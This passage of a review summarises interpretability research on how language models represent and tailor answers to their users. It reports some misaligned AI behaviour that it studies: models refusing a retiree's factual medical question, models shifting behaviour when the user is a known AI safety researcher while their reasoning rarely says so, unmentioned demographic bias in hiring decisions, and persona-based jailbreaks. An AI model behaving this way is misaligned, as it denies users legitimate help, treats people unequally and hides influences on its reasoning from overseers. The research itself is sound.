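A change that doesn't involve the decoder at all is a fairer test, because the decoder's quirks can't influence it. Choi and colleagues took theirs from work on circuits, which are small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe how to find circuits made of neurons. These are the individual units in the part of each layer that processes every token separately. They score a neuron v by

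score(v) = v × ∂m/∂v

where v is the neuron's activation and m is a measure of the output, such as the score the model gives to its most likely next words. The second factor is how fast m changes as the neuron's activation changes. Arora and colleagues calculate it in a simplified copy of the network that treats the nonlinear steps as linear for that one input.

Because the scores are calculated backwards from the output, this method is less likely than a probe to pick out information that the model ignores. But the scores are approximations. Arora and colleagues sorted the most meaningful neurons for the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas into six groups. Changing the strength of five of the groups altered the model's top answer as they expected, but changing the group labelled "state" did not alter it.

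Choi and colleagues applied the method to SelfDescribe, searched the results by hand, and identified 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they amplified the French neurons while the model processed a user's self-description, the model became more likely to write "France" as the country in that user's infobox. The decoder's answer tracked this change reasonably closely, although it had never been trained on such edits. This time the single-layer decoder did as well as the one that used every layer.

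This is good evidence that the decoder tracks something that affects the output, but weaker evidence that it tracks a belief about the user. Pushing neurons for France toward the top of their range might make "France" more likely in any blank marked "country", whoever the infobox describes. Asking for the country of a friend the user had mentioned would help show whether the effect is specific to the user.

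### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov and colleagues aimed to find one compact vector that holds a model's beliefs about the user and changes those beliefs when edited. They studied the open models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Of the 13 user attributes they chose, five are demographic, such as gender and income, and eight concern the user's manner and aims, such as emotional state, trust in AI and whether their intent is benign or adversarial.

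For each conversation c and attribute a, the model receives the conversation followed by multiple-choice questions about the user. The model's probabilities for the options, averaged over several wordings and option orders, form a belief distribution b_a(c). These answers are the only labels the method uses.

Two copies of the same model, both with fixed weights, then take different roles. The teacher processes the conversation. The student receives only the multiple-choice question, so by itself it knows nothing about the user. A matrix A compresses the teacher's activation h_T at the last token of the conversation into the user vector:

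v = A h_T

In Llama, this turns 4,096 numbers into 128. A second matrix B, the write-back map, expands the user vector to full size and adds it to the student's activation h_S at the same layer:

h̃_S = h_S + B v

The columns of B are perpendicular and have length one, so B can't make the vector larger or smaller. The student now answers the question, which gives a distribution b̂_a(c). Training adjusts A and B to minimise

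L = average over c and a of KL( b_a(c) ‖ b̂_a(c) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the options, and it is zero only when they are identical. Suppose that after reading a conversation the model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to low, middle and high income, while the student gives one third to each. The divergence is

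0.2 ln 0.6 + 0.7 ln 2.1 + 0.1 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.30

If the user vector moves the student's probabilities to 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10, the divergence falls to about 0.007. The student is not given the conversation, so it can only get this close if the vector's 128 numbers contain the relevant information.

Holmov and colleagues used about 58,000 conversations. Roughly 27,000 were real chats from the public WildChat collection, and 31,000 were adversarial prompts, which they added because hostile or manipulative users are rare in ordinary chats.

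Compressing the full activation into the user vector loses little information about the model's beliefs. In Llama, linear probes trained to predict the model's most likely answer for each attribute had a macro-F1 of 0.67 on the user vector, 0.70 on the full activation, and 0.32 on random vectors. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

To steer, they took the difference of means between the user vectors for two classes, such as users whom the model took for men and for women, and added it to the activations through B. The flip rate is the share of the model's multiple-choice answers that changed to the target class, at the best steering strength for each method:

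| Model | Through the user vector | Difference of raw activations | Random direction | Pairs where B beat a random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% | 85 of 86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% | 62 of 86 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% | 71 of 86 |

For the last column, Holmov and colleagues kept the user vector and replaced only B with a random map of the same shape. The learned map did better for most pairs of classes, so where the vector goes in activation space matters, as well as what it contains.

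The comparison with raw activations gives the user vector an advantage, however. B was trained for its effect on multiple-choice answers about the user, and the flip rate counts changes in answers to the same kind of question, while the plain difference of means had no such training. A flip rate of 78% shows that the vector strongly affects what Llama answers about its user, but Llama may not rely on it when recommending a hotel. There is some evidence beyond multiple-choice questions. Holmov and colleagues show examples in which steering changed the main character of a story or the choice of a film, and steering the inferred intent changed how often Llama refused harmful requests.

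Steering one attribute also affected the others. In Llama, answers about the 12 attributes that Holmov and colleagues weren't trying to change flipped 37% of the time. Some spillover would make sense if the model had a coherent picture of the user, since rich people are also more likely to have a degree. But four of the attributes (intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and style of interaction) have almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. For those four, the method has found a single contrast between friendly and hostile users rather than four separate attributes.

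The labels are also a problem because they record what the model answers when asked about the user, and Choi and colleagues found this kind of evidence unreliable in a larger model. The answers vary with the wording of the question, and on average 72–78% of the versions of a question produced the majority answer. Since A learns to predict answers that the model gives only after being asked, it could also learn to combine clues that the model hadn't combined during the conversation. The user vector would then represent a belief that the model hadn't yet formed.

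### Stated cues and ordinary conversation

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on stated facts work on ordinary conversations, an assumption behind much of the earlier research. They put sentences such as "I don't have much money" in front of everyday requests and trained probes to detect the stated attribute. In Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on new requests with the same kind of cue. On natural conversations, with the model's own multiple-choice answers as the target, they scored 0.43, not far above the chance level of 0.34. Scores for the other two models fell similarly, from 0.98 to about 0.4.

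Probes transferred much better from natural conversations to the stated cues than the other way around. In Llama, probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the stated cues.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that artificial cues can produce representations quite different from those that arise in natural conversation. Their training set allows a simpler explanation. Each class had just four fixed sentences, so a probe could score 0.99 by detecting those sentences, which would not help it in an ordinary chat. If the model represented stated and inferred attributes in entirely separate ways, the probes trained on natural conversations should have failed on the stated cues, but they didn't. The cue-trained probes also did somewhat better than chance on natural conversations, with an AUC of 0.66, where chance is 0.5. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes,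 which were trained on more varied statements that also mentioned other people, transferred well to names and occupations.

The practical lesson holds under either explanation. A near-perfect score on stated cues gives no assurance that a probe will work on real users.

### The default user and the geometry that models share

Within each of the three models, the user vectors for different conversations have an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, so most of each vector is common to all users. Holmov and colleagues call the average vector the default user. In all three models, their probes classified it as a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and benign intent.

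Only the benign intent had high confidence (0.98). The other results may partly reflect the questions, which had no "can't tell" option, whereas Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes had a "no information" class. The average also depends on whose conversations it includes, and Holmov and colleagues think the choice of conversations probably shaped the default.

They then compared the part of the vectors that differs between users. Using the same conversations in two models, they applied centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far pairs of users that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. CKA is 1 when the patterns of similarity are identical. It was between 0.73 and 0.79 for the three pairs of models, compared with 0.01 after shuffling.

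The representations are similar enough that user vectors can be translated from one model to another. Holmov and colleagues did this using the rotation that best aligned one model's class averages with the other's. They tested it only on cases where the two models had reached different conclusions about a user. In 53–54% of these, the second model's probe read the first model's conclusion from the translated vector, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

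Some of this agreement follows from the method, because all three user vectors were trained on answers to the same 13 questions about the same conversations. The three models also had the same most common answer for 8 of the 13 attributes. Restricting the test to disagreements addresses the simplest version of this objection, but the test still shows only that a probe can read the translated vector, not that the second model would treat the user differently.

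### Lists of concepts and written descriptions

When Choi and colleagues' decoder answers "male", nobody can tell which part of the activations led to that answer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting a bottleneck between the subject model and the decoder. An encoder describes each token's activation using only 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and the decoder receives nothing else from the subject model. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit the answer.

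The encoder and decoder first train on web text, using the subject's activations on a passage to predict the words that follow it. The decoder then trains on SynthSys. Huang and colleagues held gender and age out of this second stage, and the decoder was about as accurate on them as a LatentQA decoder with access to the full activations.

The concepts let researchers inspect the evidence behind an answer, which is sometimes odd. In one example, the system prompt describes the user as a woman, and the active concepts include female nouns and pronouns. In another, the system prompt mentions "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the relevant concepts include one for the name Jeff and one for the name Luis. The decoder is itself a language model and associates the name Jeff with men, so the decoder, rather than the subject, could be inferring "male" from "Jeff". The first stage of training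 has a related weakness, because it rewards the encoder for passing on anything that helps predict the next words of a web page, whether or not the subject relies on it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic removed the question altogether. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and the second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both train to minimise

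L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The autoencoders in their study recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Nobody tells the verbaliser what to look for, but its descriptions do mention traits of the user that the context implies, such as gender and occupation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained question-answering decoders, using Pan and colleagues' data, and found that simple rewordings of a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. These decoders also gave confident answers that were made up, and asking whether the user is Russian can suggest such an answer. The word "Russian" is therefore stronger evidence of what the model believes when it appears in an unprompted description.

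The verbaliser's descriptions also often include false details about the conversation, although general themes and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Because the verbaliser is a language model, it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Its descriptions can also include information that the later layers don't use, because the training objective rewards a complete description of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions as a source of hypotheses, which they check by other means.

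One of their cases involved a false belief about a user. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions had referred to Russian long before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker writing in English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts that had been translated into English while their answers stayed in the original language, which would teach a model to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. They later found such examples.

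## How the inferred user changes the answer

It is easy to notice when a model answers an English question in Russian, but most tailoring to the user is harder to spot because people don't see the answers others would have received. To measure it, researchers write pairs of conversations that differ only in what they reveal about the user, then compare the model's answers and the activations that produced them.

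### From a cue to a list of films

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested whether hints about a user's demographic group change the films a model recommends. They had GPT-4o write 50 sets of conversations, each with five exchanges on fixed topics. In the cued versions, every user message hinted at a group without naming it, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or asking about playground games. The neutral version had bland filler in the same places. Each conversation ended with the same request for five films. They tested cues for nine groups (three races, two genders and four age groups) on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

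They measured the change in the recommendations in two ways:

- Plot distance is one minus the cosine similarity between numerical summaries of the films' plots after the cued and neutral conversations. It picks up any change of theme.
- Tagged share is the proportion of the five films that GPT-4o associates with the cued group, minus the same proportion for the neutral conversation. A human labeller agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of films for race and 83% for gender, but only 63% for age.

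They then looked for the layers that carry the cue's effect. They ran the neutral conversation, but at one layer they swapped in the last token's activation from the cued conversation. The more this made the model's next-word predictions resemble those for the cued conversation, the higher they ranked that layer. At the ten highest-ranked layers, they measured the size of the activation contrast:

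s = ‖h_cued − h_neutral‖ / ‖h_request‖

The bars stand for a vector's length, and h_request is the activation when the model receives the film request alone. Suppose the activation is (9, 8) in the cued conversation and (6, 4) in the neutral one. The difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so if h_request has length 10, s is 5/10 = 0.5.

Cues for Black users and for children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues for White users did not change any model's recommendations. Within a group, conversations with larger contrasts tended to have larger changes in recommendations. The correlation between s and the tagged share ranged across the models from 0.72 to 0.85 for Black cues and from 0.48 to 0.80 for child cues. The highest correlation was 0.87, between s and plot distance for Asian cues in Llama-3-8B. For White cues, no correlation exceeded 0.34.

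The models may already treat an unknown user as White, so the White cues would add no information. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, by Neplenbroek and colleagues, cites a finding that Llama 3.1 8B mostly guesses "White" unless users state their race. But the cues could also have been weak, and Yan and colleagues didn't test which explanation is right.

The correlations are less informative than their size suggests. A model's output depends on its activations, so a conversation that changes the activations more will usually change the output more, whatever the change is about. s measures only how far the activation moved, not whether the movement had anything to do with race or age. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the demographic content of a cue from its topic. A model that recommends *Black Panther* after a mention of Kwanzaa may have inferred the user's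 race, or it may just be continuing the topic.

### Two cues at once

Most conversations reveal several things about a person. Yan and colleagues therefore combined cues from two categories, such as race and gender, and compared each combined conversation with versions that kept only one category's cues. They fitted the combined contrast as a weighted sum of the two single ones:

v_both ≈ αv_race + βv_gender

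The cues combine roughly, though not exactly, by addition. If the model just added the two changes together, both weights would be 1, but in Llama they averaged 0.84 and 0.80. Across all models and pairs of categories, subtracting the sum from the combined contrast left a remainder that was on average 35% as long as the combined contrast. Using only the better of the two single contrasts left a remainder 56% as long.

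Some of this agreement comes from the experiment's design, because all three contrasts subtract the same neutral activation. That alone would give weights of only about one third if the activations had equal norms and were otherwise unrelated. The combined conversation also repeats the cues from the single-cue versions, so its activations should resemble theirs even if the model infers nothing about the user.

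With two cues, the plot distance between recommendations was 28% to 38% below the sum of the distances for each cue alone. This may be partly because a list of five films has limited room. When the cues suggested a Black woman, Llama raised the share of race-tagged films by 22 percentage points but the share of gender-tagged films by only 3. For the other combinations of race and gender, the gender-tagged share rose by 8 to 14 points.

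The measure may explain some of the rest. Almost any change to a conversation can alter a film or two, and adding two plot distances counts this effect twice. Yan and colleagues also ran a stricter test on the tagged films, which corrects for the neutral conversation. They found almost no departure from addition. None of 90 comparisons was significant for the first category in each pair, and only 3 of 90 were for the second. It is unclear whether the model compresses the two cues while producing its answer.

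### Statements, hints and topics

Asking a model what it has inferred may not reveal why an answer changed. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues had the simulated users follow the stereotyped conversations with direct questions such as "What is my race?" The models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. Indirect questions revealed more. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival from "my culture", with Korean street food and K-pop.

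Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. When the stereotypes clashed with a user's stated gender, the probe on Llama's activations gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. Stereotypes affected Gemma more, and also changed its answers. It mentioned the stereotyped gender in an additional 7.8% to 26.3% of its answers to indirect questions, depending on the combination of genders.

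Studies of how models tailor answers to a user's group often convey that group in only one way, and the choice can determine the result. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of conveying it. Four used a typical name or an explicit statement, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two used an earlier conversation, written by a real person or a language model. The researchers tested ten groups on seven models and collected about 10.5 million answers to questions about health, law, salaries, politics and personal conflicts. This gave 24 combinations of task and attribute in which answers could differ between groups.

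Explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of the 24 combinations, while names in the system prompt produced them in only one. Real conversations, the most natural of the six cues, produced them in nine, and another cue produced exactly the same differences between groups in only two of those nine. For some tasks, the effect changed direction between explicit statements and earlier conversations. When users stated their age, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older people and told them to see a doctor more often, but the other age cues had no such effect.

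Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat explicitly stated information as a request to take it into account. For example, "I'm 62. What salary should I ask for?" seems to invite an answer for a 62-year-old. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found a similar difference between stated and implied information in speech models, which made little use of age and gender cues in a speaker's voice but adapted strongly to gender when it was given explicitly.

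In real conversations, the differences between groups can be very small. For *Topics as Proxies*, Neplenbroek and colleagues added a question on a subject such as salary, benefits or medical care to the end of real conversations. Where groups received significantly different salary recommendations, the gap between the two furthest apart averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other domains, at most 5% of yes-or-no answers differed. Recommended salaries varied far more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000.

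The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice best. Users who had discussed luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and those who had discussed job hunting or a tight budget got lower ones. Gemma's recommendations for two users who had discussed different topics differed by an average of $1,678 if the users belonged to the same group and $1,681 if they didn't. For two users who had discussed the same topic, the average differences were $1,494 and $1,508.

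Groups can still get unequal outcomes because they discuss different topics. Younger users talk more about job hunting, so they receive slightly lower salary recommendations on average, even if the model has never inferred anyone's age. A gap between groups therefore doesn't by itself show that the model used a belief about the user. The participants were paid volunteers, and the researchers added the same questions to every conversation, so the effects may be larger or smaller for people who bring up their own salary after months of chatting with an assistant.

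### Removing the influence of a group

If a direction in the activations carries a cue's influence, removing it should make the answer more like the neutral one. Yan and colleagues averaged the contrasts for each category to get a direction v of length one, and changed the activations at a few layers:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

With α = 1, this removes the component along the direction. They also tried strengths of up to 5, and any strength above 1 reverses the component's sign. At α = 5, for example, a component of 2 becomes −8.

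They compared this edit with an instruction to ignore demographics. On Qwen3-8B, the edit moved the films' plots away from the cued recommendations by up to 9.2 times as much as the instruction did, but at a strength of 5. The tagged films give a more mixed picture. These are changes in the share of tagged films, in percentage points, for five of the 18 cases:

| Model | Cue to remove | Other cue present | Direction deleted (α = 1) | Best strength | Instruction |
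|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Race | Age | −5.9 | −13.0 (α = 4) | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race | Gender | −1.9 | −9.2 (α = 5) | −4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender | Race | −0.9 | −16.9 (α = 5) | +2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Race | Gender | −1.7 | −3.0 (α = 2) | +2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gender | Race | +2.7 | +1.4 (α = 0.5) | −7.6 |

On Qwen, deleting the direction worked about as well as the instruction in one case and worse in the other. On Llama, the instruction reduced the number of gender-tagged films, but the edit didn't at any strength. The "best strength" column also overstates how well the edit works, because Yan and colleagues chose each strength after seeing which reduced the tagged share most. But random edits of matching size didn't reduce the race-tagged share on Qwen, so the effect there is specific to the direction.

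Removing one cue's influence without disturbing the other was difficult. The targeted share fell significantly in seven of the 18 cases, and the other category stayed unchanged in three of those. The edits did little damage to general ability, lowering accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, by at most 2.8 points.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied bias in hiring decisions. The model judged a job candidate rather than its user, so the results concern how models use demographic information about anyone they read about. In simple prompts, telling a model not to discriminate almost eliminated the bias. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed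 by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

Their edit avoids a problem with deletion, which made the user in the toy example read as more firmly adult. Karvonen and Marks instead move every activation to the midpoint b between the two groups' averages:

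h′ = h − (v · h − b)v

In the toy example the midpoint is 3.9, so the activation (2, 2) becomes (2.66, 2.88), which the probe rates as equally likely to come from a child or an adult. Applying the edit at every layer and token in four open models typically reduced the gap in interview rates to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

They had found the directions using short synthetic scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés where the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group. Without the edit, the models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges such as Howard and Morehouse over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The edit reduced this gap, which suggests that the models had linked the college to race and used that link in their decisions.

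The edit covered far more of the network than the one Yan and colleagues used, which may be why it worked better. The tasks also differ, since a candidate's race has no bearing on whether they can do the job, but an earlier mention of Kwanzaa is a reasonable clue to someone's taste in films. That mention stays in the text, so the model can still respond to it after an edit has removed the direction for race.

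### Inferred intent and refusal

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found in *Who's asking?* that whether models refused a request depended strongly on who they took the user to be. With some kinds of user, a model interpreted a dangerous-looking request more charitably.

Holmov and colleagues used their user vector, the compact summary they trained to reproduce Llama-3.1-8B's answers about its user, to predict whether the model would refuse a request. Across 390 prompts, the vector's position along the direction from adversarial to benign intent predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 88%.

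Inferred intent could predict refusals without causing them, because a plainly harmful request both makes the user look hostile and gives the model a reason to refuse whoever is asking. Holmov and colleagues therefore changed the inferred intent and left the request as it was. This changed the refusal rate much more than random edits of the same size did, while editing the inferred gender had about the same effect as a random edit. The edit to intent didn't determine by itself whether the model refused, so the content of the request still mattered.

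It is less certain what the edit changes. The direction for intent is barely distinct from a general contrast between friendly and hostile users, so the edit may change the model's overall estimate of how hostile the conversation is. It may also act partly on the model's general tendency to refuse. Either effect would change refusals without the model specifically representing what this user plans to do.

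### When the model recognises the user

Models sometimes know exactly who they are talking to. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, includes the email address of the user's account in the model's context. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce tested whether this changes how a model behaves on tasks where the user's identity shouldn't matter. They supplied an email address and a short note with a name and professional background for each of 280 identities, in four groups of 70:

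- well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers
- invented people with the same affiliations
- celebrities outside AI, such as actors and athletes
- invented members of the US general public

Each identity was tested on about 100 items in each of four tasks. The model had to state what it would do in an ethical dilemma and how confident it was that it would actually do it; estimate its chance of solving a difficult exam question; grade an assistant's reply out of ten; and respond to requests that might be harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading, and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other three tasks.

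Claude responded to well-known people in AI slightly differently, on average, than to the general public, and the differences were statistically clear. Its confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower, and its estimated chance of solving the exam questions was 1.5 points lower. The grades it gave were lower by 0.11 points out of ten. It also more often reasoned before answering, by 4 percentage points on the dilemmas and 10 on the borderline requests. The invented people with the same affiliations produced smaller shifts in the same direction for confidence and grading, so part of the effect comes from the affiliation.

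A few individuals produced much larger shifts. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence on the dilemmas fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for the general public. Claude reasoned in 25 percentage points more of the trials and was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. For Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points and substantive help fell by 13. On the borderline requests, Claude reasoned 51% of the time for Demis Hassabis, compared with 19% for the general public. Rates of outright refusal were similar for famous AI people and the public. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities, but took the top five places when Zhong and colleagues ranked everyone by the overall size of the shifts. (They found no evidence that anyone named had sought special treatment, and think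 the behaviour is almost certainly an accident of training.)

The ranking depends on the model. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the study with all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, confidence and grades again fell for well-known people in AI. But Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest overall effect, an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came second, and Askell came 45th.

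They also compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Twenty-two models were less confident on the dilemmas when the user was Askell (16 significantly). When the reply appeared as a quotation, 21 models graded it lower for her than for ordinary users (13 significantly). When it appeared as the model's own earlier turn, 22 did (12 significantly). No model shifted significantly in the opposite direction. Newer versions didn't consistently shift more or less than older ones.

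How often the models acknowledged the user in their written reasoning did change over time. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. In the main study with Claude, only 0.84% of trials explicitly mentioned the user's identity, so anyone who relies on the written reasoning to detect this kind of tailoring will miss most cases. For Sonnet, Zhong and colleagues could read only summaries of the reasoning, so some mentions may have been lost. Still, the shifts in confidence were almost as large when they switched reasoning off, so the written reasoning can't be the main cause of those shifts.

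These figures don't show how common such effects are across everything a model does. Zhong and colleagues chose the models and tasks partly because a small pilot had shown effects there, and several tasks with more objective answers had shown none. The dilemmas measure how Claude predicts it would behave, which may differ from what it would do.

The study measures only behaviour, so it doesn't show the internal mechanism. Claude may identify Askell as the user and adjust to her. But her name also appears in many texts about AI models' values and uncertainty, so its presence in the context might be enough to make Claude more cautious. Researchers could help separate these explanations by naming her in the notes as the user's colleague instead, or by finding an internal representation of the recognised user and removing it.

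### When an informed user would endorse the difference

Some tailoring is useful, such as giving a child a simpler explanation of acids. One way to distinguish useful tailoring from unequal treatment is to ask whether users would approve of the difference if they knew what the model had inferred about them and how it would have answered without that inference.

Giving every user the same medical advice isn't always best. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea wouldn't be an emergency for most men but can be symptoms of a heart attack in many women. A woman would probably be glad to learn that the model had taken her sex into account. But few retirees would endorse the refusal described in *Who's Asking? Evaluating LLM Robustness to Inquiry Personas* (2025). A model refused to answer a retiree's factual question about Parkinson's disease, apparently because it assumed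 that the retiree wanted medical advice. It had answered the same question correctly when it knew nothing about the user.

Salary advice is another case that fails the test. If a model suggested that a user ask for less money because the user had earlier looked for a cheap holiday, the user would have good reason to object on learning this. A higher figure for an older user might seem fairer if it reflects experience, but the model could ask about experience directly.

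Users would also want to know how reliable the inference is. A user might welcome advice for women after saying she is a woman, but object if the system guessed her gender from an interest in clothes. If she accepted such guessing, she would also have to accept its mistakes about other people, including men it takes for women even though they have said they are men. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that personalisation shouldn't rest on stereotypes alone, and that users should know when a model infers their identity and be able to control whether it uses the inference.

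Removing all tailoring wouldn't make the answers neutral, because a model with no information about its user still defaults to one kind of user. Holmov and colleagues found that this default was a European man with a middle income, and an answer that suits him may suit others less well. Yan and colleagues also warn that removing the direction for age could remove protection for children along with stereotypes about them. A child might not endorse a milder list of films, so a parent has to make the informed judgement in that case.

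The test has two further limits. Users might knowingly endorse flattery that does them no good. It also covers only the user, although answers often affect other people. An employer might be happy with a biased shortlist, and someone planning harm would certainly object to a refusal based on their inferred intent. The candidates' informed agreement matters in the first case, and the potential victims' in the second.

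## The direction that marks the default Assistant

A chat model's answers also depend on the character it is playing. By default this is the Assistant, but the model can play a pirate or a ghost on request, and it sometimes stops sounding like the Assistant without being asked to. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In each, they found a direction in the activations that measures how close the model is to its default character. They then tracked the models' positions along this direction during simulated conversations. The user's latest message was a good predictor of where the model's next answer would fall, and users in emotional distress were among those who moved the models furthest from the Assistant.

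### A map of characters

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, from editor and jester to oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. For comparison, each model gave 1,200 answers as itself, with either no system prompt or a plain one such as "Respond as yourself".

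A judge model then sorted the answers into those in which the model was fully in character, those in which it still described itself as an AI but showed some features of the role, and those that ignored the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the third group and, for each role, averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens in each of the other two. A role such as "robot" could therefore produce two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total.

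To find the main differences between the roles, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average vector from each role's vector, then finds the direction along which the results spread out most, which is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Suppose four roles have these vectors after the subtraction: consultant (3, 1), reviewer (3, −1), ghost (−3, 1) and bard (−3, −1). The first coordinate has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The first component therefore points along the first coordinate and accounts for 9 / (9 + 1) = 90% of the variance. PCA uses no labels, so researchers have to work out what a component means from the roles at each end.

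Lu and colleagues call the space of these components persona space. Each vector has thousands of entries, but 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The first component was very similar in all three models, and the roles' positions along it correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of models. Evaluators, reviewers, analysts and consultants were near one end, and bards, ghosts, tricksters and leviathans were near the other. Later components differed more between models and were harder to interpret. In Qwen and Llama, the second seemed to run from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager.

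The default Assistant was not one of the roles in this analysis. When Lu and colleagues added it to the map afterwards, it was near one end of the first component, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On the next nine components it was well inside the range.

### The Assistant Axis

The first component seemed to measure how much a character resembles the Assistant, so Lu and colleagues built a direction to measure this explicitly. The Assistant Axis is a difference of means:

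Assistant Axis = mean(default Assistant) − mean(fully in-character roles)

At the middle layer of each model, the difference of means had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. The paper recommends using the difference of means in other models, where the first component might measure something else.

Part of the axis seems to exist before chat training. Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma chat model's answers through its base model, repeated the PCA, and found almost the same first component (cosine similarity 0.93). But both models processed the same text, which weakens this evidence, since any model that can tell a bard's prose from a consultant's might give a similar result.

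Steering provides better evidence. Lu and colleagues added the chat models' axes to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant end made the base models write more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and write less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. The Assistant may therefore have inherited much of its character from descriptions of such people, and acquired the idea of being an AI later. Directions for single traits also form early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted trait directions from OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of its pretraining, and these could still steer the finished chat model.

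### What steering along the axis does

Lu and colleagues tested steering in the chat models with 50 roles that are already close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, a model in one of these roles usually said it was an AI that could help with legal questions or code. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it was more likely to claim to be someone else. Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience. Gemma took on non-human identities more often than human ones, and Llama took on both about equally.

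Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. The far end of the axis is an average of hundreds of roles, so there is no reason to expect one recognisable character there.

The axis affects how models respond to harmful requests as well as how they describe themselves. Steering toward the Assistant made the models harder to manipulate with prompts that assign them a harmful character. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question asked alone. With steering, the models usually still discussed the topic but gave a harmless answer.

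### Which conversations cause persona drift

Persona drift is movement of the activations away from the default Assistant during a conversation. To measure it, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the users. They wrote five user backstories for each of four types of conversation and generated 20 topics for each backstory, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each type. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user, in case one of them behaved unusually.

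In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the Assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations, where the user was working through emotional problems, and in philosophical ones about whether AI systems are self-aware. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

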